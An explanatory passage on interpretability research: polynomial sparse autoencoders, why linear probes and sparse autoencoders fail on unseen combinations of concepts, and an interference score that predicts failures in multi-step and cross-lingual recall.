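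Another possible problem is that an ordinary sparse autoencoder can only add features. It can describe "Starbucks" as "star" plus "coffee", but this doesn't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. Otherwise it needs a separate feature for the company, which hides the parts. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for pairs and triples:

reconstruction = constant + Σ *zᵢdᵢ* + Σ *zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ* + Σ *zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ*

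Here *zᵢ* is the activation of feature *i*, and each *d* is the direction that a feature, pair or triple contributes. When "star" and "coffee" are both active, the product of their activations can contribute a direction that neither feature contributes alone, much as products of colour and shape can represent binding. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each, so all the pairs share a small set of directions.

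The average F1 score for classifying texts from a single feature rose by about 8 points, while reconstruction remained about as good. The strength of a pair's interaction had almost no correlation with how often its features occurred together (0.06), compared with 0.82 for the covariance between features in an ordinary autoencoder. The pair terms therefore do more than record which features occur together.

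This supports PolySAE as a description of activations, but it doesn't show that the network multiplies concepts. The researchers also steered GPT-2 with pairs of features, and their method beat an ordinary autoencoder for 21 of 27 combined concepts. For example, steering with "canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline. But they added the two features' individual directions, not the direction for the pair, so the experiment didn't test the interaction. The improvement in classification was smallest in the largest model, at 0.7 to 4.7 points.

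### Why detectors fail on new combinations

Concepts that are easy to detect can be hard to combine. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) used a standard statistical method to extract directions for "white birds" and "small birds" from CLIP. Each direction picked out the right photographs, but their sum didn't pick out small white birds. They found that concepts combined well when the directions for different categories, such as colour and shape, were roughly at right angles, so they designed an extraction method that enforces this. Their method combined concepts perfectly on simple computer-drawn objects, but on birds it did no better than the standard method (0.648 compared with 0.663, where 1 is perfect).

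*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains how new combinations of concepts can mislead a detector. Networks appear to encode more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. Suppose a two-dimensional layer encodes three concepts, with at most two present at once. Concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−1, −1).

| Concepts present | Activations | In training? | Probe for A: "first number above 0" |
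|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 1) | yes | present |
| B and C | (−1, 0) | yes | absent |
| A and C | (0, −1) | no | absent (wrong) |

The probe is right on both training combinations and wrong on the new one. The new combination can still be identified, because no other set of at most two concepts gives (0, −1). In this small example, another weighted sum would also work, because four times the first number minus twice the second exceeds 1 only when A is present. Nothing in the training data favours that sum over the simpler probe.

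In larger layers, a weighted sum of activations may not be enough to recover a concept. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method but about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical layer has 4,096. A linear probe can therefore fail to recover a concept even if the concept adds a fixed direction to the activations.

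A sparse autoencoder is nonlinear, but its encoder learns a fixed procedure from the combinations in its training data. Sparse coding instead runs a new search for each input to find a small set of concepts that explains it. In simulations with up to 10,000 concepts, sparse coding given the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, so the other detectors' failure was avoidable in principle.

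The autoencoder's encoder seemed the most likely cause, so the researchers replaced it with sparse coding but kept the directions the autoencoder had learned. This hardly helped, and they concluded that the main problem was the directions, many of which were substantially wrong. A classical method for learning directions did better with up to 500 concepts, reaching an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it also learned poor directions and did worse than the probe.

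The simulations provide strong evidence for this diagnosis because the true concepts are known. The evidence from real language models is weaker. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2, the classical method averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. But these tasks didn't withhold any combinations of concepts, and the researchers know of no public benchmark for natural text that does.

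### Predicting which combinations will fail

If overlapping directions cause failures, an auditor may be able to predict those failures from the concepts alone. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the overlap with a score called compositional interference. For two concepts, it is half the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions, so it ranges from 0 for directions at right angles to 0.5 for identical ones. In the example with three concepts, A and B score 0, while A and C score about 0.35.

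The researchers first trained small transformers on commands such as "jump left twice", varying how many of the possible commands appeared in training. Commands whose concepts overlapped more were harder, except for models that got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

The researchers then tested language models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, using only questions for which a model could answer both steps. To measure interference, they used the angle between the activations for "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell", after subtracting the average for similar prompts. When they grouped the questions by interference, its correlation with accuracy was −0.855 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Two larger models from other families showed similar relationships.

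The score also helped predict whether a model that knew a fact in English could recall it in another language. Lu and colleagues compared the activations for the English fact with a set of directions typical of the other language. The score was predictive for every language in two Llama models and for every language except Chinese in Qwen. They suggest that Qwen, which was trained heavily on both English and Chinese, may store facts directly in Chinese and so not need to combine the English fact with the Chinese directions.

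These results strongly suggest that measuring concepts separately can reveal something about how a model composes them. An auditor who has fitted concept activation vectors already has the directions needed to compute a similar score, and could use it to decide which combinations to test first. But the information comes from how the concepts relate to each other, which a list of the concepts the model represents doesn't include.

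The predictions are also less precise than the correlation suggests, because averaging over groups of questions hides much of the variation between individual questions. Lu and colleagues used 10% of their examples to choose which layer to measure, so an auditor would probably have to test some combinations before predicting the rest.

The score also predicts whether a model will answer correctly, not whether it identifies the author first. A model that associated *1984* directly with 1903, the year Orwell was born, would also count as a success.
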